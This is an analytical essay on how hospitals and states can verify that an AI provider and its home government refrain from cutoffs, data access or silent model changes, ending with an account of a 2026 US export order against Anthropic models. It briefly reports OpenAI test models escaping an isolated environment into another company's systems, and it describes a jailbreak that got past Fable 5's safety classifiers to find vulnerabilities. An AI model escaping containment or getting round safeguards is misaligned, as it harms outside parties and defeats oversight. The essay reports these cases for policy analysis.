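# How states and firms verify the restraint of a technology provider they depend on but cannot inspect

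## What does it mean to depend on a provider you cannot inspect?

Technological dependence is the reliance of a state or firm on a technology that it does not control and cannot quickly replace. Much of this dependence is sensible. Few countries, for example, would gain from launching their own navigation satellites if they could be sure of access to someone else's. Dependence becomes a problem when the buyer cannot inspect the technology and the seller, or a government with authority over the seller, keeps some power over it after the sale. The buyer then has to judge from indirect evidence whether they are refraining from using that power. Artificial intelligence has made this an everyday problem, because most of the strongest AI models run on computers that their makers or a cloud company control, and customers reach them over the internet.

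In a hypothetical but ordinary arrangement, a hospital group in Portugal uses an American company's model to draft discharge letters and check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. The hospital is the dependent, the company that makes and runs the model is the provider, and the United States, whose law can compel the company, is the home state. The product is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It consists mainly of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, but the hospital does not hold them. When a doctor asks for a letter, the hospital sends the patient's notes to a data centre, where the provider's machines run the model on them (a step called inference) and send back a draft. Restraint here means that the provider and the home state do not use their powers over the hospital.

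### Five powers, and who would notice

A provider's most obvious power is to withdraw the service, or the updates and parts that keep it running. The American government can also force a cutoff, a power that *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) traces to sanctions and export-control law. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led the developer Anthropic to disable its two most capable models for every user. Providers can also act on their own. As Chavez points out, SpaceX controlled its satellite internet service, Starlink, and limited Ukraine's use of it without an American order.

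A provider can also read what the hospital sends. Encryption protects records in storage and in transit, but the model needs readable notes, so encryption alone doesn't protect them during processing. A provider's home state can legally compel it to hand over the same records (compelled access), and American secrecy orders can keep a customer from ever learning that the provider did so.

The provider can also change how the model behaves. It can retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions that precede every request, add a filter, or send some requests to a cheaper model, all under the same product name. If it does not tell the customer, this is a silent change, which need not be hostile to do harm. A cost saving that makes the prescription checker miss one more drug interaction in a thousand would hurt patients as surely as sabotage would, and the hospital would find it just as hard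 to detect.

The provider may also sell the hospital a model that is not its best. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a specialised Anthropic model that in mid-2026 was available only to approved American institutions and certain trusted partners. The hospital might never need such a model to draft letters, but it might need one to defend its network if attackers have something comparable.

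Finally, a provider or its home state could use an unreleased capability against the dependent, for instance to find holes in the hospital's network or to prepare for a negotiation with the ministry that funds it. It could do this even if the hospital were not a customer. There is much better evidence that such capability exists than that anyone has deliberately used it against a customer. Anthropic reports that an early version of its strongest model, working alone, found serious security holes in all the major operating systems and web browsers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, under internal test with reduced safeguards, had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and entered the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski read that episode as a failure of containment by the people in charge, which seems right, and it means that a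 model under test can harm an outsider even when nobody has ordered an attack.

The five powers differ most in what the hospital would see.

| Power | Would the dependent notice? | How soon? | Who could order it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the service | Yes, if the service stops; less clearly if only updates stop | Minutes for the service, months for missing updates | The provider; the home state, through sanctions or export controls |
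| Read the data | Usually not | When someone gives notice, which may be never | The provider; the home state, by legal demand or by its own interception |
| Alter behaviour | Only if the change is large or the dependent keeps re-testing | At the next test, or after errors pile up; a narrow change may never surface | The provider; the home state, by pressure on the provider |
| Withhold the best capability | Yes, if the provider announces the better model; otherwise not | On announcement, or on a later release | The provider; the home state, through export licences |
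| Use unreleased capability against the dependent | It might notice the harm, seldom the source | After the harm, if at all | The provider or the home state |

Cutoff gets most of the political attention, and it is the easiest of the five to observe. When the service works, the hospital can see that nobody has cut it off, but it can't tell from that whether anybody has read its records.

The home state's legal authority also varies by the power in question. Chavez documents statutes that let Washington cut off access or read data, but describes none that would let it order a provider to secretly change a model's answers. The case for that last power rests on a looser inference that a government able to block a product's export can also bargain over how the product behaves. Woodward and Rogoyski offer some support for this inference, reporting that the more widely used of the two Anthropic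 models returned to foreign users in July 2026 with tighter guardrails.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, gives the standard account of the harm dependence can do. It distinguishes sensitivity, the harm an outside change does before the dependent party has altered its own policies, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has adjusted. In the book's example, two countries that import the same share of their petroleum may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one of them can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

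Two hospitals can be equally sensitive to a cutoff but differ greatly in vulnerability. Suppose a cutoff costs each hospital €100,000 a week in overtime while doctors write letters by hand. Hospital A has already tested a substitute model, so it switches in two weeks and then pays €5,000 a week more than it did before the cutoff. Hospital B needs 39 weeks to find, test and install a substitute, which then leaves it €40,000 a week worse off than before. Their sensitivity is the same, but B's vulnerability is eight times A's. Because B takes longer to switch, it also spends €3.9 million on overtime before its substitute is running, compared with €200,000 for A.

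Both terms fit cutoff well, but they fit the provider's less visible powers badly, because a dependent can adjust only to something it knows has happened. A hospital cannot adjust to a change it has not noticed, and if somebody has already read its records, switching suppliers does not undo that.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

Keohane and Nye's early account dealt mostly with pairs of countries, while *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looked at the shape of whole networks. Farrell and Newman argue that a few hubs come to carry most of a network's traffic, because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has many connections and users gather where other users are. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, not statecraft. But the hubs are mostly in rich countries, above all the United States, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways.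 It can collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or it can limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Besides jurisdiction over the hub, a state needs domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States, if its allies agreed, could both watch other states and cut them off in financial messaging (the SWIFT network, through which banks send each other payment instructions). In internet communications it could watch, but it lacked the institutions to force other states off the network. For frontier AI, the June 2026 order supplied the institutional means that had been missing, and Woodward and Rogoyski call it a chokepoint being closed.

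The analogy with SWIFT is a little loose. A bank has to use SWIFT because other banks do, whereas a hospital gains almost nothing from other hospitals using the same AI model. AI customers depend on a handful of providers mainly because building an equivalent model is expensive. A customer that can find a good enough substitute can therefore leave its provider more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT, but a customer without one cannot. Farrell and Newman's two effects, in which states monitor a flow or cut it off, also leave out part of the table. A provider can instead keep the connection open and change what it sends back.

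### Goods that use does not reveal

Economists call qualities that ordinary use does not reveal credence qualities. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), adding it to an existing distinction between qualities a buyer can judge before purchase, such as the colour of a coat, and qualities a buyer discovers in use, such as the taste of tinned fish. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient's experience after the operation is the same whether or not the organ was diseased, so the patient cannot tell whether the operation was necessary or done only for profit.

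The hospital is in the same position with its AI provider as its patients are with the hospital. It can tell from using the service whether it is up, how fast it is and whether the letters read well. Whether anyone else read the notes, and whether the prescription checker is the one its pharmacists approved in the spring, are credence qualities, which ordinary use does not reveal. Darby and Karni claimed that such qualities are expensive to judge, not that judging them is impossible. A pathologist can examine a removed appendix, for example, but the patient needs one who is competent, has access to the tissue and has no share in the surgeon's fee.

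### Three kinds of opacity

The hospital's pathologist would have three separate things to examine, none of which the hospital can see, and evidence about one may be worthless for assessing another.

The product itself is one of the things a customer cannot fully inspect. Access to a model's weights would not show what the model will do in the way that source code can sometimes show what a program will do. People write source code, and an auditor with enough time can search it for the line that sends patient records to an outside address. Weights are produced by an automatic process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and a single behaviour usually arises from many of those numbers at once. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a given output, and notes that different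 explanation methods can credit the same output to different features of the input. Its examples include an image classifier that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow behind them. Tran regards this opacity as an enduring property of such systems, but that view is partly a forecast about research and could prove too pessimistic.

The hospital also cannot inspect the provider's conduct: which model it ran, what it logged, which staff looked at the data, and which legal demands it met. Even if the hospital understood the model perfectly, it could not tell whether that model wrote today's letter or who kept a copy of the notes. Running an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) on its own machines would remove most of the uncertainty about conduct, but the hospital would understand the model no better than before.

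Finally, customers cannot see capabilities that the provider has built, or is building, but has not released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly equally between research and serving users. So roughly half went to work that customers do not see, and that even a thorough audit of the hospital's own contract would not cover.

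Providers have ordinary reasons for secrecy. Tran lists competitive advantage, the fear that published weights would help people remove safeguards, and governments' growing tendency to treat disclosure as a security risk. A provider's silence is poor evidence of bad conduct, because well-behaved providers have the same reasons to keep quiet.

### How concentrated the dependence is

Computing power is one measure of how many others are in the hospital's position, because training or serving frontier models at scale requires a great deal of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The Chinese figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's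 total through 2025.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave an older, higher estimate, with the United States holding about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent of the performance in its dataset. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still puts the two countries' combined share at 90 per cent, based on Epoch data from June 2025. The sources for the 90 and 82 per cent figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that computing power has spread to other countries.

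Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its geography. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The network became more lopsided over those two years, whereas Keohane and Nye, in later editions of their book, expected lopsided networks to even out as rivals filled the gaps. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for only 20 to 30 per cent of the total. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of theirs from the big cloud companies, so the hospital's provider depends on other providers too.

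Companies in the United States and China have also developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to CNAS. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points on Arena, a public leaderboard, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Newer models have since replaced both. A state or firm that wants to leave an American provider without giving up much quality will mostly find Chinese models. Unless it can run the weights itself, it will then depend on a provider whose home state is China.

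Governments have responded by backing "sovereign AI" projects. CNAS (2026) counted 67 countries and the European Union doing so by mid-2026, up from 16 governments in 2023. But more than three-fifths of the projects in its index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The American chip designer Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country could control the whole chain from minerals to applications. Readers might discount that study because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to the Brookings Institution, which co-produced it, but the CNAS counts are consistent with its conclusion. If the hospital moved its letters to a new data centre outside Lisbon, it would very probably still depend on American chips.

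## When does a provider have reason to hold back?

A provider that could read the hospital's records or degrade its service usually has a financial reason not to, because it wants to keep the hospital as a customer. That reason can be strong or very weak, depending on what the provider would gain from an abuse, how likely the hospital is to find out, and whether the hospital could then switch providers.

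### Promises that stop paying

Suppose the provider promises, before the hospital signs, never to train its models on patients' notes. The provider may well mean it. Three years later, a competitor is overtaking it, training on the notes would help it catch up, and nobody outside the company would know. Keeping the promise is no longer in the provider's interest. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even if nobody lied, so the hospital learns little by judging the managers' sincerity at signing.

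The hospital's bargaining position also weakens after it signs. Before signing, it could choose among several products. Three years later, its staff know one product, its records system connects to that product, and leaving has become expensive. The provider can now worsen the terms by nearly as much as leaving would cost the hospital, which economists call the hold-up problem. In the earlier comparison, a substitute would leave Hospital A €5,000 a week worse off and Hospital B €40,000. Even if switching were free, the provider could raise A's weekly bill by almost €5,000 and B's by almost €40,000 before either had a financial reason to leave. Instead of raising the bill, it could demand something of similar value, such as the right to keep patients' notes for longer.

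Customers who expect this connect fewer systems to the product, or pay for a second one they would rather not buy. The provider then loses sales, so it too would benefit from being able to make a promise it could not break.

### A condition for restraint

A little arithmetic shows how much the hope of future business can deter. Let v be the profit that the provider earns from the hospital each year, and let δ be the value today of one euro of next year's profit. If δ is 0.9, next year's euro is worth 90 cents now, the following year's 81 cents, and so on. If the relationship would otherwise last indefinitely, all the profits from next year onwards are worth

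δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

With v = 1 and δ = 0.9 this comes to 9, or nine years' profit. Now suppose that one abuse would bring the provider a gain g, that the hospital would discover it with probability q, and that the hospital would then permanently withdraw a share e of its business. The provider expects to lose q·e·δv/(1 − δ), so it holds back if

g ≤ q · e · δv/(1 − δ).

The limit on the right is 9 if the hospital always finds out and can move all its business. It falls to 0.9 if the hospital finds out one time in ten, and to 0.27 if it can also move only 30 per cent of its business. The table gives the same limits in euros for a provider that earns €100,000 a year from the hospital.

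| The hospital's situation | q | e | Largest gain the provider would pass up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds out, can leave completely | 1 | 1 | €900,000 |
| Finds out one time in ten, can leave completely | 0.1 | 1 | €90,000 |
| Finds out one time in ten, can move 30 per cent | 0.1 | 0.3 | €27,000 |
| Always finds out, cannot leave | 1 | 0 | €0 |
| Never finds out, can leave completely | 0 | 1 | €0 |

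The deterrent depends on detection multiplied by the ability to leave, so it disappears if either is zero. A hospital with excellent monitoring can detect abuse but can't leave if it has no alternative supplier, and having three alternatives doesn't deter abuse that the hospital has no means of noticing. In the third row, doubling q or doubling e would have the same effect, so the hospital should start with whichever is cheaper to raise.

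*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule for companies under data-protection law. A company complies if its gain from not complying is smaller than ρ(F + L), where ρ is the probability of detection, F is the fine and L is the other losses from detection. The paper concludes that regulators should care more about detection than about the size of the fine. The formula supports this, since a higher ρ increases the expected loss from both F and L, while a higher F increases only the expected fine.

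### How far the assumptions matter

All these inputs are invented, so the condition illustrates how they relate but is not an estimate for any real company. Some of its simplifications are harmless. For example, the limit would be the same if a provider could abuse its position every year instead of once, as long as the chance of discovery were the same each year, because an abuse that is not worthwhile this year will not be worthwhile next year either.

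A delay in losing business weakens deterrence more. The calculation assumes that the hospital's business starts to leave within a year. If a secrecy order hides the abuse and the losses begin only in the fifth year, the provider is deterred only from abuses that gain it up to 5.9 years' profit, instead of 9, even if discovery is certain and all the business leaves. The value of δ matters still more. A company that is close to bankruptcy, or that expects its next model to make its present customers unimportant, may care much less about next year's revenue. At δ = 0.5, the limit falls from 9 years' profit to 1.

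A provider has more reason to hold back from abusing one customer if others would react too. If a thousand similar hospitals would react to the same scandal, the provider has a thousand times as much to lose, and this is probably the best commercial protection a small customer has. But it covers only abuses that become public, and a provider that can exploit one hospital's records can often exploit the other 999 as well, so it also has more to gain.

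*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) presents a model with much the same structure, in which a state keeps to a deal only if the fear of losing its benefits outweighs the temptation to arm in secret. The hospital is in a weaker position than the states in that model, because a provider that has copied its notes has no reason to show anyone, whereas a state that succeeds in arming reveals it at once to bargain with its new strength. If an attempt to arm succeeds with probability 0.2, and monitors notice a failed attempt with probability 0.1, the state faces punishment with probability 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. The provider faces only the 0.1 chance of being noticed.

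Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitors never accuse an innocent state, and they note that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain. The same would be true for the hospital. If its tests flagged honest providers as often as dishonest ones, a provider would gain nothing by being honest, however high that rate was.

### How often to check

The hospital can raise q by checking, but checks cost money. Game theorists study the resulting contest as an inspection game. Suppose that an abuse gains the provider 1 if the hospital does not check and leaves it 9 worse off if the hospital does. If the hospital checks at random with probability p, the provider can expect an abuse to bring it

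1 × (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p.

This is zero when p is 0.1, so checking one time in ten removes the incentive to abuse, and checking slightly more often makes abuse an expected loss. The checks have to be unpredictable, because a provider that knows when one is coming can behave well just for that date.

The checks must also be able to detect abuse. If each check would catch half of all abuses, the hospital must check one time in five. If it would catch one in ten, the hospital must check every time, and if it would catch fewer, even checking every time is not enough to deter the provider. Reading discharge letters for signs that somebody has copied the notes would not deter the provider, because the letters would look the same whether or not anyone had copied them.

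Random checks are much better at catching widespread abuse than a single targeted act. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate the difference for tampered computer chips. Testing one chip in every thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a single one. By the same logic, a provider that quietly moved all its customers to a cheaper model would be far more likely to be caught than one that altered the answers about a single patient.

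Repeated audits are more likely than a single audit to catch a defect that persists. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a defect in an examined control 80 per cent of the time. One audit catches a given defect with probability 0.32, and three annual audits catch it with probability 0.686. The paper's formula does not support its conclusion that the frequency of audits matters less than how well each one detects defects. Three audits that never missed a defect in an examined control would catch it with probability 0.78, while six of the original audits would catch it with probability 0.90. These figures assume the defect is present at every audit, so they do not apply to something the provider did once and left no record of.

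So far the hospital has checked at a fixed rate, but it has incentives of its own. If the provider always behaves, checking seems wasteful and a finance director will want to stop. Once the checks stop, abuse becomes profitable again. Since the two sides cannot settle the matter in advance, both end up acting unpredictably. Suppose a check costs the hospital 1 and catching an abuse saves it 20. The hospital will be indifferent between checking and not checking when the provider abuses its position 5 per cent of the time, so the rate of abuse settles at that level.

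The 5 per cent abuse rate depends only on the hospital's costs. If the provider's loss on being caught rose from 9 to 19, the hospital would need to check only one time in twenty, so it would check less often and the abuse rate would stay the same. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies a game of this kind to one AI system that does a task and another that audits it, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It also cites laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the punishment more than the theory predicts. Heavier penalties therefore probably reduce abuse, though by less than policymakers might expect.

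The hospital can escape the paradox by paying an outside auditor in advance to check 12 per cent of the time, whatever happens. The provider then faces a fixed risk of being checked and does better by behaving. But the hospital must keep paying every year for checks that find nothing.

### Two restraints are needed

The discussion so far concerns a provider that wants to keep its customers. The provider's home state has no subscription revenue to lose, because it sells nothing to the hospital. But it can give the provider an order that the provider cannot refuse, even if the provider has every reason to hold back.

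Suppose that in any given year the provider holds back with probability 0.98 and its home state with probability 0.95. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold back is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 in a given year and 0.931⁵, or about 0.70, over five years. Although each party looks dependable, the hospital faces about a 30% chance that at least one of them will fail it in that time. Replacing the provider with a perfect one would raise the five-year figure only to 0.77, while halving the home state's yearly chance of failure would raise it to 0.80. On these numbers, the home state is the larger risk, and a hospital that spends all its effort vetting the company leaves that risk unaddressed.

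The two failures may not be independent, since a war or a trade dispute could cause both. Any dependence would have a limited effect on the five-year figure. It would be 0.77 if the provider failed only in years when the government also failed, and about 0.70 if the two never failed in the same year. The yearly probabilities affect the figure far more, and nobody has a good way to estimate them.

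What could restrain a home state, if not revenue? Aarne and Petrie offer one answer in a model of two great powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Each values continued cooperation at 1. Breaking the agreement starts a race, which the first to break it wins with probability p. Winning is worth W, but the race ends in catastrophe for both with probability c. The agreement is stable if

W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

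If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, neither side should defect unless it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that in the model, defeat by a rival is as bad as catastrophe, which is unrealistic and in some cases makes the agreement look more stable than it would be.

Little in the model should reassure Portugal. A country with no frontier programme cannot race, so a home state that turned on it would almost certainly win. Setting p to 1 makes defection worth 1.35, against 1 for cooperation, and without a race the lower risk of catastrophe would also do less to deter the home state. Mutual fear might restrain the United States and China towards each other, but a dependent ally has to rely on the home state's interest in trade, bases, votes and its reputation with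 other allies. Those interests can be substantial, though they are much harder to quantify.

### How to earn trust

A provider or government that intends to hold back can try to prove it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their words believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, as when a leader makes a public pledge that voters will punish her for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by spending resources at the outset, as when a government mobilises troops. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the first idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was working on how the United States could convince others that it would go to war for distant allies.

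A provider ties its hands if it accepts a €1 million penalty for misusing patients' notes. When the hospital detects misuse one time in ten, as in the third row of the table, the largest gain the provider would forgo rises from €27,000 to €127,000. That increase is only a tenth of the penalty, because a penalty deters secret misuse only to the extent that someone can detect it.

A sunk cost does not change the provider's later incentives. If the provider has spent €3 million on a separate data centre for European hospitals, the money is gone whether or not it keeps its word. The spending can still be evidence of what kind of company it is. Suppose a provider planning to keep its word expects €5 million from the relationship, while one planning to exploit its customers expects €2 million before they find out. Only the first would spend €3 million to win the hospitals' business. But if exploitation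 would bring in €6 million, both would build the data centre, and the hospitals would learn nothing from it.

Kydd (2000) proved a more general version of this point for states that distrust each other. Costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy states will. He applied the result to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. A Soviet leader bent on expansion would have found it much harder to pull troops out of Eastern Europe than one who wanted to end the confrontation.

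Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two further types of signal and tests all four in experiments. Each could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only one, which Quek calls reducible costs, also did so when the costs were low. The sender incurs these costs in advance but can partly recover them through its later conduct. A commercial equivalent would be a deposit that the provider gets back after several years of clean audits, which would be cheaper for an honest company than a data centre.

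Governments can also bind themselves through institutions. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argued that a state that emerges dominant from a major war can reassure weaker ones by joining institutions that limit its own freedom of action. The weaker states get rules, regular consultation and some say in decisions, which make it costlier for the leading state to dominate or abandon them. In return they accept its leadership. A home state could in principle do the same for AI, by giving dependents a vote, or at least a hearing, before it orders a cutoff. (Whether any government has given assurances worth relying on is a question for the discussion of contracts and treaties.)

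Such institutions seldom bind a powerful state tightly. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats them as weak commitments that may be more useful as costly signals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse other countries with powerful AI, expects stronger mechanisms to be available if several countries agree on them together. It suggests writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the specification that a model is trained to follow, though it concedes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. It also notes that becoming able to make binding promises may give a country's adversaries a reason to coerce it into making more of them. A home state might therefore avoid binding itself even if it has no plans to abuse anyone.

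### Intentions can change

Many realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, would consider all this signalling irrelevant. In the strictest version of this view, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) attribute to offensive realists, states have to assume the worst about one another's intentions, so even two peaceful states end up competing. A signal sent in 2026 is evidence about the people who sent it, but by 2030 the home state may have a different president and the provider a different owner. A long record of good behaviour has the same weakness. Ten years without known abuse show that the provider did not find abuse worthwhile in that period, or that nobody noticed it, and are little evidence of what the provider would do in a year when its government is at war.

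The objection has some historical support. The great powers' naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s, when, as Coe and Vaynman record, political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them. But the treaties kept spending on battleships lower for more than a decade, and a government that assumed the worst in 1922 would have forgone those savings.

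The weight of the objection depends on what the hospital has at stake. If it can check again every year and switch providers within weeks, it needs to trust the provider only for short stretches, and a change of intention will do it little harm. If it has handed over thirty years of psychiatric records, it cannot get them back whatever it discovers later, so it should give the worst case much more weight. For the same reason, protections are more valuable if they still work after the provider's leadership or intentions change, as with an audit the hospital has already paid for or a substitute it has already tested.

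### Inspection that reveals too much

Regular inspection could make up for signals that go stale, but states often don't want it. Coe and Vaynman offer an explanation. An inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it learns than to keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than that limit allows, no agreement is possible, even when both states would be better off with one.

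A state can refuse an inspection because it is hiding what the inspectors are looking for, or because they would see something else it wants to keep secret. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a stark example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide.

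Some arms-control negotiators found ways to verify compliance with limited inspections or none. The naval treaties needed no inspectors, because spies and newspapers could see a battleship under construction. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. Its 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union allowed much narrower access. At one missile plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

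AI providers have a similar worry. An auditor with full access to the hospital's provider might see other customers' data, the company's security arrangements and perhaps the weights, and a thief who got into the auditor's files would see them too. Tran also gives a rough measure of the commercial value of secrecy, citing a now-dated estimate that openly available models trailed proprietary ones by five to twelve months. A trusted third party could in theory look at everything and report only whether the provider had kept its word. Coe and Vaynman warn that each side must believe such a monitor is impartial and impossible to infiltrate, and the inspectors in Iraq did not meet the second condition.

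*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies and finds that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is also used throughout a state's other activities. Telling the versions apart requires intrusive inspection, which is dangerous when the technology is so widely used. Nuclear technology has only the first problem, so states have been willing to let inspectors into their reactors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI has both, which puts it in a "dead zone" for agreements, along with cyber weapons and anti-satellite systems.

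Vaynman and Volpe's forecast concerns limits on military AI between rival states, and much of what the hospital wants to know is narrower. An auditor can find out whether the provider kept a copy of the hospital's notes without learning what the company's models could do in a war, so a check like the missile sensor may be possible. The forecast fits unreleased capabilities much better, because an inspector could hardly establish whether a provider's next model can break into hospital networks without learning a great deal about what else it can do. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states watch how others behave instead of trying to limit what they possess. They accept that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That is tolerable for some kinds of damage, but not for the theft of medical records.

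## What happened when access to frontier models was withdrawn in 2026?

The last section used an invented 5 per cent chance that the home state would misbehave in any year, but in 2026 dependents got some real evidence. In June the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and in August OpenAI told a business customer that it would stop supplying it. For most of the year the US defence department also argued in court that it could not safely depend on Anthropic, which put one of the world's most powerful customers in roughly the same position as the hospital.

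### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Many of the safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model when a request looks like preparation for a cyberattack.

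At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It was an "is informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Such a letter tells a named company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may allow without one. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

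The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. This may have helped foreign customers, because an order that hurt only foreigners would probably have had fewer critics in Washington. Providers now have a reason to learn to sort users by nationality, and if they do, the next order could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans.

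Press accounts differ on how much the letter explained. Bloomberg reported that it gave no basis for the restrictions and only referred to laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick pointed to possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts could be right if the letter named a danger but gave no evidence for it.

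The evidence came from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day of the order, that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

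Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested other models on the same material. All of them could reproduce the exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withholding Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence officers did not deny them any capability shown in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the report could check it.

The government could have argued that a small hole in the safeguards might be a sign of a larger one, which would have been a better argument than the one the report supported. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so only the safeguards kept the public from what Anthropic itself considered the most effective model for finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic replied that it had expected small holes. It sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so whatever a minor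 jailbreak lets through is probably harmless. The dangerous case would be a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities, and nobody had found one in thousands of hours of testing. This is a sensible defence of the design, but to rely on it a government would have to assume that nobody will find one later, and Anthropic itself thought that somebody probably would.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the measure had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). States and firms that depend on a provider therefore can't count on a slow review to give them warning of the next order.

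### How the models came back

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

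In return, Anthropic accepted three conditions, according to a letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company would look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

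As part of a broader collaboration, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for the testers' research, and an early look at its reports on attackers. It trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's own figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. If they did think that of the old safeguards, the original order is harder to justify.

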